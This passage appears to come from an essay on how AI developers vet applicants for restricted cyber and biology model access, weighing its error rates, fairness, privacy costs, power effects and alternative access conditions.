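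A worse test narrows that middle range from both ends. If it caught half of the malicious applicants and still rejected 1 per cent of the honest ones, testing would be the best policy only between about 0.2 and 20 expected deaths. A test could realistically perform this badly, because malicious applicants can study the published requirements and prepare for them.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If the test's mistakes were purely random, nearly all the honest people it rejected would get in on their second attempt, but a malicious applicant who applied every week for a year would also have about a 41 per cent chance of getting in. Both estimates are probably too high, because real mistakes aren't purely random and a reviewer should notice a 20th application. They still show that an appeal should require better evidence rather than just another try.

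The $1,000 figure may be about right for most applicants, but a rejected vaccine researcher might have saved thousands of lives. A wrongful refusal can also come when the user urgently needs access. Poireault quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that left Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, unable to use frontier models while responding to an attack. Developers can reduce such losses by approving likely defenders before an emergency.

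### What the companies have disclosed about results

To replace the invented figures with real ones, researchers would need to know how many people apply, how many the companies reject and how many approved users turn out to be malicious. OpenAI and Anthropic give none of these numbers in their guides for applicants. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, an online summary of the company's plans, describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams but doesn't include the number of applicants.

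The guides do give some evidence of how well the process runs. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and apologised. It invited them to reapply but did not promise to restore their access. The fault may have let in people OpenAI had not properly checked, or may only have left their records incomplete.

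Companies could publish useful figures without revealing their methods. The number of refusals they later reversed would give a minimum for the honest people rejected, since some never appeal. The number of approved users caught misusing a model would give a minimum for the malicious people let in, since some are never caught. These figures would still help outsiders judge whether the real error rate was closer to 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

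### People without an institution

The most obvious unfairness is that proxies favour people with a respectable employer. Suppose that 950,000 of the honest applicants in the example work for well-known organisations and 50,000 work alone or in small laboratories. If the test wrongly rejects 0.5 per cent of the first group and 10.5 per cent of the second, the overall rate is still 1 per cent. But the second group accounts for more than half of the 10,000 people rejected, although it makes up only a twentieth of the applicants. A company could truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy while wrongly rejecting more than a tenth of the honest applicants who work alone or in small laboratories.

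Geography makes this worse, because Daybreak isn't available in every region. Ticong, in *GPT-Rosalind*, reports that access to the biology models began with business customers in the United States, and that the special plan for academic laboratories is still open only to American universities. A laboratory close to an outbreak may need such a model most urgently but be unable to afford the security systems that an American drug company already has.

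The companies have made some allowances. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants from any country. Independent researchers and people who maintain free software can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access without being well known if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of free usage to help open-source developers fix security flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund helps developers who can't afford the model, but it doesn't help people whom Anthropic won't approve.

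Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest a more general remedy, which is to match the checks to the risk of the tool and the form of access. A developer keeps control of a model it hosts, so it can check people who use the model online much less strictly than people who download it. Google DeepMind does this with a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use it online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download its parameters.

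This would help many people whom a single strict test shuts out. An independent researcher might never qualify to download a powerful virus-design tool, but she could run her analysis on a hosted version that blocks the most dangerous requests. Carter and Butchello would leave completely open only the tools with the lowest potential for misuse.

### Character and privacy

Some people will object that a technology company shouldn't judge anyone's character. Gordon and Ragonese's psychological profiling is open to this objection, since a shy or angry person might score badly without being dangerous. The AI companies mostly avoid the objection by asking about work, identity and security instead. Anthropic may refuse an applicant only because it couldn't confirm who they were.

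Applicants who are refused access may never learn why. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed, and OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* warns that unsuccessful applicants won't get detailed feedback because there are too many of them. If people in a particular country or profession began to need this access to do their jobs, an unexplained refusal could damage a career. The companies can reply that detailed reasons would teach liars what to write next time. An independent reviewer could see the reasons in confidence and correct mistakes. Carter and Butchello also want hosts of biological tools to use transparent, consistently applied criteria.

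Vetting also reduces people's privacy. An applicant may have to hand over a photo ID, and the company may then keep her conversations, which could describe an unpublished vaccine or a flaw in her employer's network. Those records would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control, though individuals will presumably still have to trust the company. This loss of privacy seems justified for a capability that could be used to break into a power grid, but it would be much harder to justify for ordinary medical questions, which people should be able to ask without giving their names.

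### Power among the approved

Trusted access also gives more power to those who receive it. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the company's partners, which include Accenture, IBM, PwC, Cisco and CrowdStrike. These partners can use the restricted models to protect their customers, but the customers don't get access to the models. A hospital with no security experts benefits because it can hire a partner without going through the vetting. But a small security firm without approval has to compete against rivals whose tools will do work that its own tools refuse.

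This resembles the enhanced elite that Bostrom and Roache feared, except that its members are companies. A company that starts with a good reputation gets the best tools, does better work with them and earns an even better reputation. Developers could weaken this cycle by giving each restriction an expiry date and setting requirements that small firms can meet.

Governments gain power as well. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the American government, so a power company in another country may depend on Washington's opinion of it to test its own grid with the best tools. Consulting the American government is reasonable because it may know things about the applicant that Anthropic doesn't, but it also has trade disputes and rivalries unrelated to misuse. Sparrow's fear that a false moral ranking could entrench the people at the top applies here even though nobody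 has ranked anyone's morals, because those who decide whom to trust can come to choose applicants who are friendly to them.

### What happens when open models catch up

Vetting can't keep a capability from malicious people once an open-weight model offers the same thing, as Kimi K3.1 Pro already does for many hacking tasks. OpenAI expects biological capabilities to keep spreading too, and says it aims to build defences with trusted partners before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm.

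The value of a head start depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose that approved users can fix 10 per cent of the remaining serious flaws every month. If open models are eight months behind, defenders will have fixed about 57 per cent by the time attackers catch up, but only 27 per cent if the gap is three months. A defender who waits two months for approval loses a quarter of an eight-month lead and two-thirds of a three-month one.

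Once open models have matched a capability, developers should usually relax the checks on access to it, since anyone can download similar help for free and the checks would mainly inconvenience honest people. Some checks may still be worth keeping if the hosted model is easier to use or more reliable.

### Conditions other than intention

Since intentions are so hard to judge, a developer might do better to set conditions for access that don't depend on them. Existing programmes combine several such conditions.

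| Condition | Example | Whom it stops best | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good intentions | A statement of purpose, psychological profiling | People who reveal harmful aims | Convincing liars |
| Competence | Security certificates, past work | Careless beginners | Malicious experts |
| Accountability | Verified identity, a named supervisor, kept records | People with something to lose | Attackers who don't mind getting caught |
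| An approved task | The network owner's permission, a list of banned experiments | People who stray from the task | People who disguise harm as the task |

Competence is the easiest of these to test, because an examiner can set a problem and check the answer. Requiring it prevents accidents and keeps dangerous capabilities away from the millions of novices who lack other means. But it also gives the most help to experts who may need only one more step to cause a disaster, and withholds help from beginners, who often benefit most in harmless work. A competence test therefore suits dangerous laboratory techniques better than checking one's own code for flaws.

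Accountability can deter misuse even when nobody knows what a person intends. A scientist who is tempted to misuse a model may hold back if her name is on every request and a colleague reviews the records. OpenAI relies on this when it requires a named supervisor and a report within 24 hours. An identity check reveals little about what someone intends, and is useful mostly because it makes them easier to find afterwards. But the people Persson and Savulescu fear most may not care about punishment, and an institution with bad aims won't report itself.

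Conditions on the task are most promising for computer security, because every network has an owner who can give or refuse permission. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse forbids work done with malicious intent and work done without authorisation. The company can ask for proof of authorisation, but it can only guess at intent. Technical limits can then hold the user to the agreement. Goller recommends restricting which systems an AI agent can reach, so that it can't move from the network it has permission to test into somebody else's.

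Biology has no equivalent of the network's owner, since nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. The closest substitute is a safety committee that approves a particular project at one laboratory. The vaccine researcher's committee could register the ingredients she works with, and her assistant could then give exact toxic doses only for those ingredients. A poisoner in the same laboratory could still ask about them, but his questions would be recorded under his own name, and colleagues who handle the same substances could read them.
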